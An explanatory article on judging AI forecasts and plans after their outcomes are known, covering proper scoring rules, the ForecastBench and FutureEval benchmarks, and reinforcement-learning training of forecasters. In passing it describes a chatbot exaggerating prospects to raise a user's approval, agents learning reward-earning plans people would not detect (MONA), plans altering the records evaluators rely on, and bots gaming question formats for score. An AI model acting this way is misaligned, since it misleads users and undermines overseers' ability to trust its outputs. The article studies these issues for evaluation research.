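# Proper scoring, delayed resolution and hindsight approval for AI forecasts and plans

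## What it takes to judge an AI's output after the fact

After-the-fact evaluation means judging work once its consequences are known, rather than when it is delivered. Meteorologists have argued since the nineteenth century about how to do this for weather forecasts. AI researchers now face the same problem because large language models produce forecasts and plans whose worth nobody can see when they are produced.

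Suppose someone asks a model about a bill before a legislature, and it answers that there is "a 70% chance that the bill passes by June". Someone else asks for a business plan for a bakery and receives twenty pages. Nobody can mark either answer right or wrong when the model gives it. A careful reader can check the plan's arithmetic, or notice that the forecast ignores a committee vote, but the facts that matter most do not exist yet. The person who asked about the bill will know by July whether it passed, while the one who asked for the plan may need two years to find out whether the bakery works.

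The delay matters to anyone who holds that an AI system is aligned (roughly, that it behaves as people intend) when an evaluator approves of its outputs. The evaluator is the person, group or model that decides whether an output counts as good. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a machine that estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano concedes that a chess program of this kind plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which are not always good.

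As developers train models on harder tasks, people may lose the ability to check the outputs efficiently. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes this concern under its usual name, scalable oversight. Some proposals try to help evaluators judge an output when it is produced. In debate, for instance, two models defend different answers and try to convince a verifier. Evaluators can also wait for the outcome. A reader who could not have assessed the committee politics in March can look up the vote in July, and Christiano lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources an overseer might use.

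### Foresight and hindsight

A forecast can be judged once its question resolves. "Resolution" means both the moment that fixes the answer and the answer itself. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines an event question by its resolution criterion (for example, what counts as a bill passing) and its resolution date. The forecaster may use only information available before the forecast, and observes the outcome only afterwards. The time between forecast and resolution is called the horizon.

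A plan has consequences but no resolution in this strict sense. In foresight approval, the evaluator judges an output before its consequences appear, while in hindsight approval the evaluator judges it after seeing them, whether real or simulated.

One reason the two differ is plain ignorance of the future. Another is that the output can change what the evaluator expects. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, formalize this for a user who consults a chatbot and then acts on its advice. Let s be the state of the world, z the user's state of mind after the conversation, and EU(s, z) the benefit the user can expect from acting in that state of mind in that world. Then:

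foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b is the user's belief about the world. It depends on z, which the conversation has just shaped. P is the belief of a world model, a system that predicts what happens next, and designers can keep its information w separate from the conversation. A chatbot that exaggerates the bakery's prospects can raise the foresight value without improving anything, but it can affect the hindsight value only through what the user goes on to do.

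But hindsight is not always safer. *MONA* (2025), a training method from Google DeepMind, has an agent optimize only a short way ahead, while the approval it receives takes the longer future into account. This is meant to keep the agent from learning multi-step plans that earn high reward but that people would not want and might not detect.

### Scoring a forecast so that honesty pays

A formula can do much of the work of evaluating forecasts. A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster expects the best score only by reporting the probability it believes. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, though others may tie with it (*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, 2005, the report version of a 2007 article that became the standard review).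 A rule that gives one point when the outcome the forecaster rated likelier happens is proper only in this weaker sense, because someone who believes 70% expects the same score from reporting 51% or 99%.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes the bill will pass with probability p and reports r. With probability p the loss is (1 − r)², and with probability 1 − p it is r². The expected loss is

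p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The term p(1 − p) does not contain r, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. The term (r − p)² is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, which makes the score strictly proper. At p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25 for a report of 0.9.

The rule fails if the difference is not squared. Suppose the loss is the plain distance between report and outcome. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports r then has an expected loss of p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r. At p = 0.7 this is 0.7 − 0.4r, which falls steadily as r rises. The forecaster expects to lose 0.42 by reporting honestly and 0.30 by reporting 1, so the forecaster should claim certainty. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a similar example with three outcomes. A friend believes in 70% sun, 20% cloud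 and 10% rain, and receives a payment equal to the probability placed on the actual weather. The friend expects 0.54 by reporting those beliefs and 0.70 by reporting 100% sun.

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the squared rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He complained that forecasters were "playing the system" because they found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. His original formula adds up the squared errors over all categories and runs from 0 to 2. For a yes/no question, it gives exactly twice the value of the version above (*RCProb*, 2026), so anyone comparing published Brier scores has to check which version each one uses.

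The other common choice is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. The expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p, so this rule is strictly proper too. The forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of −0.61 from reporting 70% and −0.76 from reporting 90%.

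The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on rare events. Suppose a forecaster believes an accident has a 1 in 100 chance but reports 1 in 1,000. This raises the expected Brier loss by 0.009², or 0.000081, the same amount as reporting 50.9% when the forecaster believes 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the first error raises the expected loss by about 0.014 and the second by about 0.00016, a nearly ninetyfold difference. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, traces the difference between the rules to how sharply each penalizes a small error when the true probability is p. This sensitivity is always 2 for the Brier score, but for the logarithmic score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

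Because of that sensitivity, a forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens receives a score of minus infinity, which is awkward for anyone training a model on the scores. Treating any probability below, say, 0.001 as 0.001 avoids this, but *AlphaBet* (2026), a method for training language models to forecast events by rewarding good forecasts, includes a proof that the score is then no longer proper. Someone who believes an event has a 1 in 2,000 chance loses nothing extra by reporting zero if the event happens, since the floor applies either way, and gains slightly if it doesn't. The method's experiments use the Brier score, which needs no floor.

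### Where proper rules come from

The Brier and logarithmic scores belong to an infinite family of strictly proper scoring rules. Apart from some technical conditions on infinite scores, every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex function. This is a function whose curve bends upwards, so that any tangent line lies below it except at the point of contact. Every such function also yields a strictly proper rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces this result from John McCarthy's 1956 characterization for finite sets of outcomes to the complete version by Gneiting and Raftery. The commonly used form is named after Leonard Savage, who published it in 1971.

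For a yes/no question, call the curve G and its slope G′. With higher scores better, a forecaster who reports r receives

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the event happens,

S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r) if it does not.

Geometrically, the score for reporting r is the height of the tangent to the curve at r, read at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes p expects a score equal to the tangent's height at p, which is G(r) + (p − r)G′(r). The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the forecaster does best by reporting p, which makes the tangent touch at p. The Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, comes from G(r) = −r(1 − r). At 0.7, the height of this curve is −0.21 and the height of the tangent drawn at 0.9 is −0.25, which are the two expected losses from the example of the bill with their signs reversed. The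 logarithmic score comes from G(r) = r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

The argument also works in reverse. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in the forecaster's belief. Under a proper rule, an honest forecaster always gets the highest of these lines, so their expected score follows the lines' upper edge, which is convex, as Frongillo and Kash (2012) observe in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*.

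The curve G(p) is the score an honest forecaster with belief p expects. Because it bends upwards, new evidence never lowers that expected score on average, and the gap between the curve and its tangent measures the value of the evidence. A proper rule therefore gives forecasters a reason to look for evidence.

### Honesty is not knowledge

Having an incentive to find things out doesn't guarantee that a model will know them. If a model sincerely but wrongly believes that the bill has a 95% chance of passing, a strictly proper rule still gives it every reason to report 95%.

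Good calibration doesn't prove much either. A forecaster is well calibrated when, for example, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Forecasting 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on the original scale of 0 to 2. The actual forecasts, which partly distinguished wet occasions from dry ones, scored better, at 0.19. Gneiting and Raftery describe forecasts repeating the historical average as "calibrated by construction, but often lack sharpness", where sharpness is how concentrated the stated probabilities are.

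MacKay shows how the average Brier score separates these qualities. The score equals f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency of the event, minus a term for how far the actual frequencies in the forecaster's groups of cases differ from f, plus a term for miscalibration within the groups. If 30 of 100 days are wet, a forecaster who says 30% every day has a loss of 0.21. Another says 10% on fifty days, of which five are wet, and 50% on the other fifty, of which twenty-five are wet. That forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a loss of 0.17. Because the first term depends on f, scores on different sets of questions are not directly comparable. A forecaster who knows only the overall frequency has a loss of 0.25 where rain falls on half of all days and 0.09 where it falls on one day in ten.

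Luck makes forecasts harder to judge. If the bill fails, the 70% forecast may still have been sound, because events with a 70% chance of happening should fail to happen three times in ten. MacKay calculates that over 100 questions about even-odds events, a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off still has a 16% chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance is 2%. So it takes hundreds of resolved questions to judge forecasters whose skill differs by this much.

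The reward also has to rise in step with the score. A prize for first place, or a bonus above some threshold, generally removes the incentive a proper scoring rule gives forecasters to report their real beliefs. MacKay saw this in the football tournaments that the mathematics department at York runs. A player in second place near the end does better by gambling on extreme forecasts than by reporting real beliefs. MacKay, leading the 2010 contest with a few games to go, switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead.

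### Why a plan has no such rule by default

These formulas can't score the bakery plan, because it states no probability and its outcome is a mixture of money, debts and working hours. An evaluator has to choose a scale for weighing these, whereas the outcome of a yes/no question is 1 or 0 no matter who looks it up. The bakery also opens only once, so luck can't average out over hundreds of cases.

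Scoring a forecast attached to a plan, such as a 60% chance of profit within two years, would measure the quality of the forecast, not the plan. An honest 60% forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.24, while an honest 5% forecast for a hopeless plan has an expected loss of less than 0.05. A planner who cared only about the score would therefore prefer the hopeless plan.

Asking the evaluator to rate the plan in hindsight avoids this problem, but the evaluator can still choose a bad scale. In Christiano's example, an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge with a 1% chance of collapse, and the evaluator knows whether it will hold. If the evaluator gives 1 to whichever action turns out best and 0 to the other, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for stopping, so the agent crosses. Christiano suggests giving the top rating to the action that was best given what the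 agent knew, or making the ratings reflect how bad each mistake is. If a needless stop earns 0.995, for instance, stopping has the higher expected rating. Besides the outcome, the evaluator must also know what the agent could have known for the first remedy, and how much worse a collapse is than a delay for the second.

### The conditions

Judging an AI's output after the fact, whether by formula or by approval, depends on four conditions. The most basic is that an outcome occurs and somebody observes it. Organizers sometimes have to annul a question, withdrawing it without an answer and leaving its forecasts unscored. If no outcome will ever be available, one fallback is peer prediction, which scores each report against other people's reports.

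The outcome must also arrive in time to be useful. Neyman gives the example of forecasting how much the Earth will warm over the twenty-first century. The answer will come too late to train or correct the model that made the forecast.

The situation that the output addresses also has to occur. "If the sponsors accept the amendment, the bill has an 85% chance" is a conditional forecast, so it can't be scored if they refuse. Similarly, if someone turns down a plan for a bakery, nobody learns how the bakery would have done.

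Finally, the output must not influence the outcome or the evaluator. The derivation of the Brier score assumes that the report r does not affect the probability p. This assumption fails for a performative forecast, one whose publication changes the probability of the event. For example, a widely read forecast that the bill will pass may rouse its opponents. Xu and colleagues list this feedback among the open problems for AI forecasters. Plans can also influence the evaluator, for example by changing the records that a later judgement will rely on.

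Researchers have tried to judge forecasts and plans when each of these conditions is missing. Public benchmarks that score AI forecasts as events resolve come closest to meeting them all. Self-resolving markets pay for forecasts on questions that will never have an answer, and forecasts of catastrophe up to 2100 will not resolve for decades. Decision markets score forecasts about actions that people may never take. The hardest cases are forecasts that change the events they predict and plans that change the evidence used to judge them.

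## ForecastBench and FutureEval: scoring AI forecasts as events resolve

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a public leaderboard of AI forecasting ability. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI bots compete against each other and against professional human forecasters. Both organizations collect forecasts before anyone knows the answers and score them as the questions resolve. Earlier benchmarks mostly used questions that had already resolved, so a model might have learned the answers in training.

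### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system that gathers questions every night from nine sources. Four are prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which supply "market questions" that people have written and are already forecasting on. The other five are databases, such as ACLED, which tracks conflicts around the world. The system fills in templates to produce "dataset questions", such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date.

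Every two weeks the organizers release a new set of questions, and AI teams have 24 hours to submit forecasts. For a market question, teams give one probability that the event will happen. For a dataset question, they give up to eight probabilities, with horizons from 7 days to 10 years.

The system checks for new answers each night. It scores a dataset forecast when the forecast's date arrives, and rescores it if the database later revises the figure. Market questions can stay open much longer. Until the platform resolves a question, the system scores each forecast by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast from the day before. Once the question resolves, the ordinary Brier score replaces this provisional score.

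Unlike the final score, the provisional score rewards forecasters for matching the crowd. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance but expects tonight's crowd forecast to be 50%. Honestly reporting 70% would lose 0.04 tonight, while reporting 50% would lose nothing. Karger and colleagues defend the method by arguing that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. If the platform annuls the question, however, no outcome ever replaces the crowd forecast. The nightly update drops invalid and low-quality questions from the bank, which keeps them out of later rounds.

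A team could also improve its score by skipping hard questions, so the organizers fill in each missing forecast, using 50% for a dataset question and the crowd forecast for a market question.

Difficulty is a bigger problem, because teams that enter in different months answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores are not directly comparable. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score to deal with this. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, worked through the published code in *The Copier Line* (2026). By that account, the main leaderboard measures a market question's difficulty as the Brier loss of the market price on the day forecasts were due, and subtracts it from the forecaster's own loss. A negative result means that the forecaster beat the market. Superforecasters, people with consistently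 excellent records in forecasting tournaments, had an average loss of 0.0830 on questions where the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173.

The leaderboard displays these results as a Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always forecasting 50% scores 50%, and perfect foresight scores 100%. One reader objected that the index is not strictly proper. On a single question, it depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards forecasts more extreme than the forecaster's actual belief. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the point but noted that its rankings do not change. The rankings follow the average Brier score, and converting that average to the index preserves their order.

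### The claim of parity

Thirty-nine superforecasters answered ForecastBench questions in July 2024 and clearly beat the best language model (p < 0.001). On 16 July 2026 the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

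The institute used "parity" to mean that its test found no statistically significant difference between the systems and the superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, so if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. All are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so equal accuracy remains possible, but a slightly less accurate system could easily produce a p-value of 0.14 too.

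Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It mainly objected that the institute had compared improving AI systems with "a frozen human baseline". The superforecasters had answered once, in 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update. Good Judgment says they do not normally forecast this way, and cites randomized trials in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.

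The institute had already conceded part of this in its announcement. It said that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. These caveats address the age of the baseline but not the complaint about people working alone.

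The human sample is also small. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, compared with 521 of their dataset questions, yet the two categories count equally in the overall score. According to Dominus, the AI entrants answered none of those 57 questions. The claim of parity on market questions therefore depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment.

Good Judgment also worried that forecasters could copy market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters on its main leaderboard a recent market price with each market question, and the institute had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus calculated that submitting this price unchanged would score 70.93 on the Brier Index as of August 2026. Superforecasters scored 4.67 points more than that, and Cassi 5.67 points more. The institute's own baseline models scored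 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for multiple testing, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus points out that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster will often agree with a good market. Still, the price alone could account for most of a high score on market questions.

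### Professionals and bots in the same season

FutureEval avoids the frozen baseline because Metaculus has its professionals forecast in the same season as the bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the January to April 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots took part. Ten professionals answered 100 of the bots' questions, 99 of which counted. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts or discussion.

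Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer. If it had used the questions that both groups answered, it would have picked some bots that were merely lucky on them, which would have inflated the bot team's score. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability),

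where both probabilities are those given to what happened. This is the difference between two logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100. Suppose the bots say 70% and the professionals 80%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or −13.4. If it does not, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or +40.5. The bots can expect −2.6 if the true probability is 80% and +2.8 if it is 70%, so over many questions the more accurate team comes out ahead.

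| Season | Bot team's average score | p-value (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 |

The first four p-values come from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus synthesis, and the last comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The spring value in the table is twice the one-sided value of 0.247 that Metaculus published. An average of −20.03 means that the bots typically assigned about 18% less probability, in relative terms, to what happened than the professionals did. An average of −1.25 means they assigned about 1% less.

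The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be due to chance. In July 2026 Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus as saying that its professionals had led every comparison "by a large margin", because Metaculus did not publish the spring results until September.

The last two rows are null results, which do not show that the teams are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is compatible with a modest lead for the professionals, a smaller lead for the bots, or no difference, but rules out a gap like that of 2025. The summer p-value of 0.935 means that if the teams were equal, a gap of 0.26 or more in either direction would turn up 93.5% of the time. It is not the probability that the teams are equal. The change from spring to summer was not significant either (p = 0.784).

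Other analyses of the same data still favour the professionals. In spring they did better than the bot team on 64% of the questions, though when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. Nine of the ten professionals also finished above every individual bot in spring, but only four did by summer.

### How many questions it takes

These intervals are wide because one question provides very little evidence about skill. For example, if two forecasters answer the same questions, the per-question differences between their Brier losses might have a standard deviation of 0.15 and a true average of 0.01. A forecaster who is always off by 10 percentage points has an expected Brier loss 0.01 higher than one who knows the true probabilities.

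Over n independent questions, the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.15/√n on each side of the observed average. It is as narrow as the gap itself when

n = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 860.

Even then the study would miss the gap about half the time, because the observed average is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To detect the gap 80% of the time, the organizers would need about 1,770 questions, calculated by replacing 1.96 with 2.80.

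The same calculation applies to FutureEval. The spring interval implies that the head-to-head score had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. If the professionals' true lead were 1.25 points, Metaculus would need roughly 1,700 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At about 100 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting them would take more than five years, and the bots would change during that time.

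This calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If questions come in groups of m, and the differences within a group have correlation ρ, the required number of questions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, and 860 questions become about 1,900. ForecastBench is exposed to this problem because it asks for forecasts on the same data series at several horizons. An unexpected recession would affect the accuracy of many of them at once. In FutureEval, Metaculus gives less weight to some bot-only questions whose answers may be linked.

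### Wording, resolution and annulment

More questions do not help if the recorded answers are wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 95% chance, another gives it 85%, and it happens. The 95% forecast beats the other by 0.02 on the Brier score. If the organizer wrongly records that the event did not happen, the 95% forecast loses by 0.18, as much as it would gain over nine correct resolutions. A strictly proper rule rewards forecasters for reporting their honest probability of the recorded answer, even when that differs from the true one. If 2% of answers were recorded the wrong way round, a forecaster who was 99% sure of an event would do best to report about 97%.

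The format of a question can affect scores as much as its subject does. Metaculus originally set up a question about Airbus's monthly aircraft deliveries to allow fractional answers. Some bot makers raised their scores on questions like this by putting all their probability on whole numbers, which takes no knowledge of the subject. Human forecasters could not easily do the same because they had to enter their forecasts by clicking on a screen. Metaculus later converted such questions to a whole-number format.

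Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in the spring tournament because they had no usable answer. Annulment protects forecasters from arbitrary scores, but the annulled questions are not a random sample. For example, a US government shutdown stopped officials from collecting the data needed for one question in another project, so anyone who had foreseen the shutdown and its effects got no credit.

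That question is one of 1,499 that AI agents wrote and resolved almost without human help (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*). Some agents proposed questions based on news articles and company forecasts and made the wording precise, and others then checked each question for quality, ambiguity and resolvability. Several months later, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, a fourth agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also gave an answer.

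To measure the errors, an expert forecaster resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. Three should have been annulled, and the agents had caught only one. The agents had also answered two other questions wrongly. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 3.9% of the questions need annulment (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the automated resolver is wrong 4.9% of the time (1.6% to 9.8%). They compare the first figure favourably with Metaculus's historical annulment rate of about 8%, but 8% lies inside their interval, so a sample of 100 is too small to show which rate is lower. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions and judged 12 (8%) to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

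The time savings are large, though. Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, or about 325 hours for the full set. The questions also seem to measure skill, since stronger models did better on them. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, compared with 0.179 for the older, smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The agents had the most trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it hasn't happened. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that the US Treasury hasn't added five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. Answering that question requires a search of the official database, and the Gemini agents got it wrong.

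An organizer can avoid many of these problems by asking only questions that are easy to resolve, but this changes what the benchmark measures. Bosse and colleagues required the top rating for resolvability and kept only about one in nine of the 14,073 questions their agents drafted. Good Judgment complains that some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, can be settled from a sports database, whereas Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks for which data are sparse.

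Delayed resolution also skews the sample of questions that can be scored. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment noted that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons and towards dataset questions. The ten-year forecasts from the July 2024 round will not resolve until 2034.

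## Training forecasters on resolved questions

The scores that benchmarks use to rank forecasters can also be used to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. This has worked especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer immediately. A forecast can't be graded until its question resolves, but then a strictly proper scoring rule can supply the reward without anyone judging the model's reasoning.

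### From an outcome to a reward

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on 5,120 yes/no questions about politics, economics and companies. For each question, the model saw only news published before a cutoff date, reasoned in writing and gave a probability. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news and decided what had happened. It could make mistakes, but it never saw the forecasts, so the forecaster could not learn to influence it. All the events were over before training began, so nobody had to wait for answers.

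The model made four separate attempts at each question, and each attempt received a logarithmic score. The training algorithm, a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracted the average of the four scores from each score to get that attempt's advantage. A positive advantage makes the attempt's line of reasoning more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Subtracting the average removes some of the luck, because a surprising outcome tends to lower all four scores together.

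Suppose the four attempts give an event probabilities of 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and its true probability is 70%.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.44 | +0.72 | −0.09 |
| 60% | −0.04 | +0.32 | +0.07 |
| 70% | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.09 |
| 90% | +0.37 | −1.07 | −0.06 |

Over many such events, training favours the 70% forecast, as a strictly proper rule should.

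Turtel and colleagues tested the trained model on 293 Metaculus questions and on 500 questions they generated from news. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, Metaculus | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.218 | 0.173 |
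| Same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.229 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.191 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 0.060 |

Training lowered the Brier score by 27% on the Metaculus questions and by 19% on the generated ones. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size.

The untrained model forecast poorly, however. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, hardly worse than the untrained model's, and a logarithmic score of −0.69, better than the untrained model's −0.72. The comparison also lacks a forecaster who always answers with the overall frequency of "yes". If 23% of the Metaculus questions resolved "yes", always answering 23% would score about 0.18 on the Brier scale, the same as the trained model. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning how often events happen in general, rather than from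 reading the news better.

### Noisy lessons

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecast has the best expected score, but a model learns from one outcome at a time. In the four-forecast example, the honest 70% never has the highest advantage, because 90% scores best if the event happens and 40% scores best if it doesn't. The model can learn that 70% was right only by combining updates from many similar questions.

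Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much this noise matters, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one copy of a small model for getting close to the right answer. For other copies, Levy treated each answer as a percentage and replaced it with a random draw, so that an answer of 60 became 100 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise. A further copy was rewarded only for formatting its answers properly. After 512 problems, the copy trained on the right answers was right about 75% of the time, and the copy trained only on formatting about 67.5%. The copies trained on random draws averaged about 65%, so the noisy feedback was, if anything, worse than no feedback on the answers.

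Levy's models did no better when trained on the outcomes of real forecasting questions, and ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy then rewarded them for matching prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to those prices than Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But this method trains a model to agree with the crowd, and it requires questions that a crowd has already forecast.

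In October 2026 Levy added a note to the thesis, regretting that the experiments had kept a standard GRPO step that harms calibration. Levy believes this weakened the results for training on outcomes, so the thesis can't show how much of the failure was due to noise. Turtel and colleagues left the step out, and their larger model did learn from outcomes alone.

### How a training step can undo an honest score

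The step divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group, which puts easy and hard questions on a common scale. In the example, the four forecasts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.29 if the event happens and 0.66 if it does not. Dividing by these numbers more than triples the 90% forecast's advantage when it is right, from 0.37 to about 1.25, but increases its penalty by only about half when it is wrong, from 1.07 to about 1.61. The 90% forecast now has the highest average advantage, 0.39, compared with 0.29 for the honest 70% forecast.

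*AlphaBet* includes a general formula for this effect. When the groups are large, the training step favours the forecast that would be best if each outcome k had a probability proportional to

q(k) / (σ(k) + ε),

where q(k) is its actual probability, σ(k) is the standard deviation of the scores when k happens, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, 0.7/0.29 and 0.3/0.66 are in a ratio of about 84 to 16, so the model learns as if the event had an 84% chance. The incentive stays honest only if the standard deviation is the same for every outcome. Subtracting the group average, by contrast, leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged.

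Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that the distortion can reinforce itself. As forecasts rise above 50%, the scores vary more when the event doesn't happen, which further weakens the penalty for overconfidence. In their simulation, a simple model had to learn the probabilities of 20 kinds of event. With the division, it learned to report 1% for every kind less likely than 50% and 99% for every kind more likely. Without it, the model was almost perfectly calibrated. They saw the same pattern when they trained a language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, where the calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

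Measuring only accuracy would have missed the problem, because forecasts rarely moved from one side of 50% to the other in either experiment. AlphaBet's tests on real events showed the same pattern. When the logarithmic score was the reward, the Brier score (on the original scale of 0 to 2) was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it, but accuracy did not differ significantly. With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another, instead of producing overconfidence.

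### Rewarding a guess without rewarding a bluff

The reward can also be too small for a model to learn from. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions with no list of possible answers, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model names one answer and gives a probability q that it is right. Its score, a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, is 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong.

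Three rewards were compared on a validation set of 207 questions. Rewarding accuracy alone produced such poor calibration that the models would have scored better by always reporting zero confidence. Rewarding the Brier score alone fixed this, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its attempts. Adding a point for each correct answer to the Brier score reduced such answers to about 4% of attempts, and gave higher accuracy with a Brier score at least as good.

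The expected rewards explain the difference. If the answer has a true probability p of being right, the expected Brier reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The expected score is highest, at p², when the reported confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is correct. On a hard question where the best guess has a 5% chance of being right, that is 0.0025, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence scores 0. Guessing is still the better policy, but the model is very unlikely to learn this from such a small difference among noisy outcomes.

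With the extra point, the expected reward is p + p² − (q − p)². The expected reward for the same guess is now 0.0525, 21 times as much as before. The added p doesn't depend on q, so the model can't raise it by exaggerating its confidence, and q = p is still the best report. Since p + p² rises with p, the model also does best by naming the answer it considers most likely.

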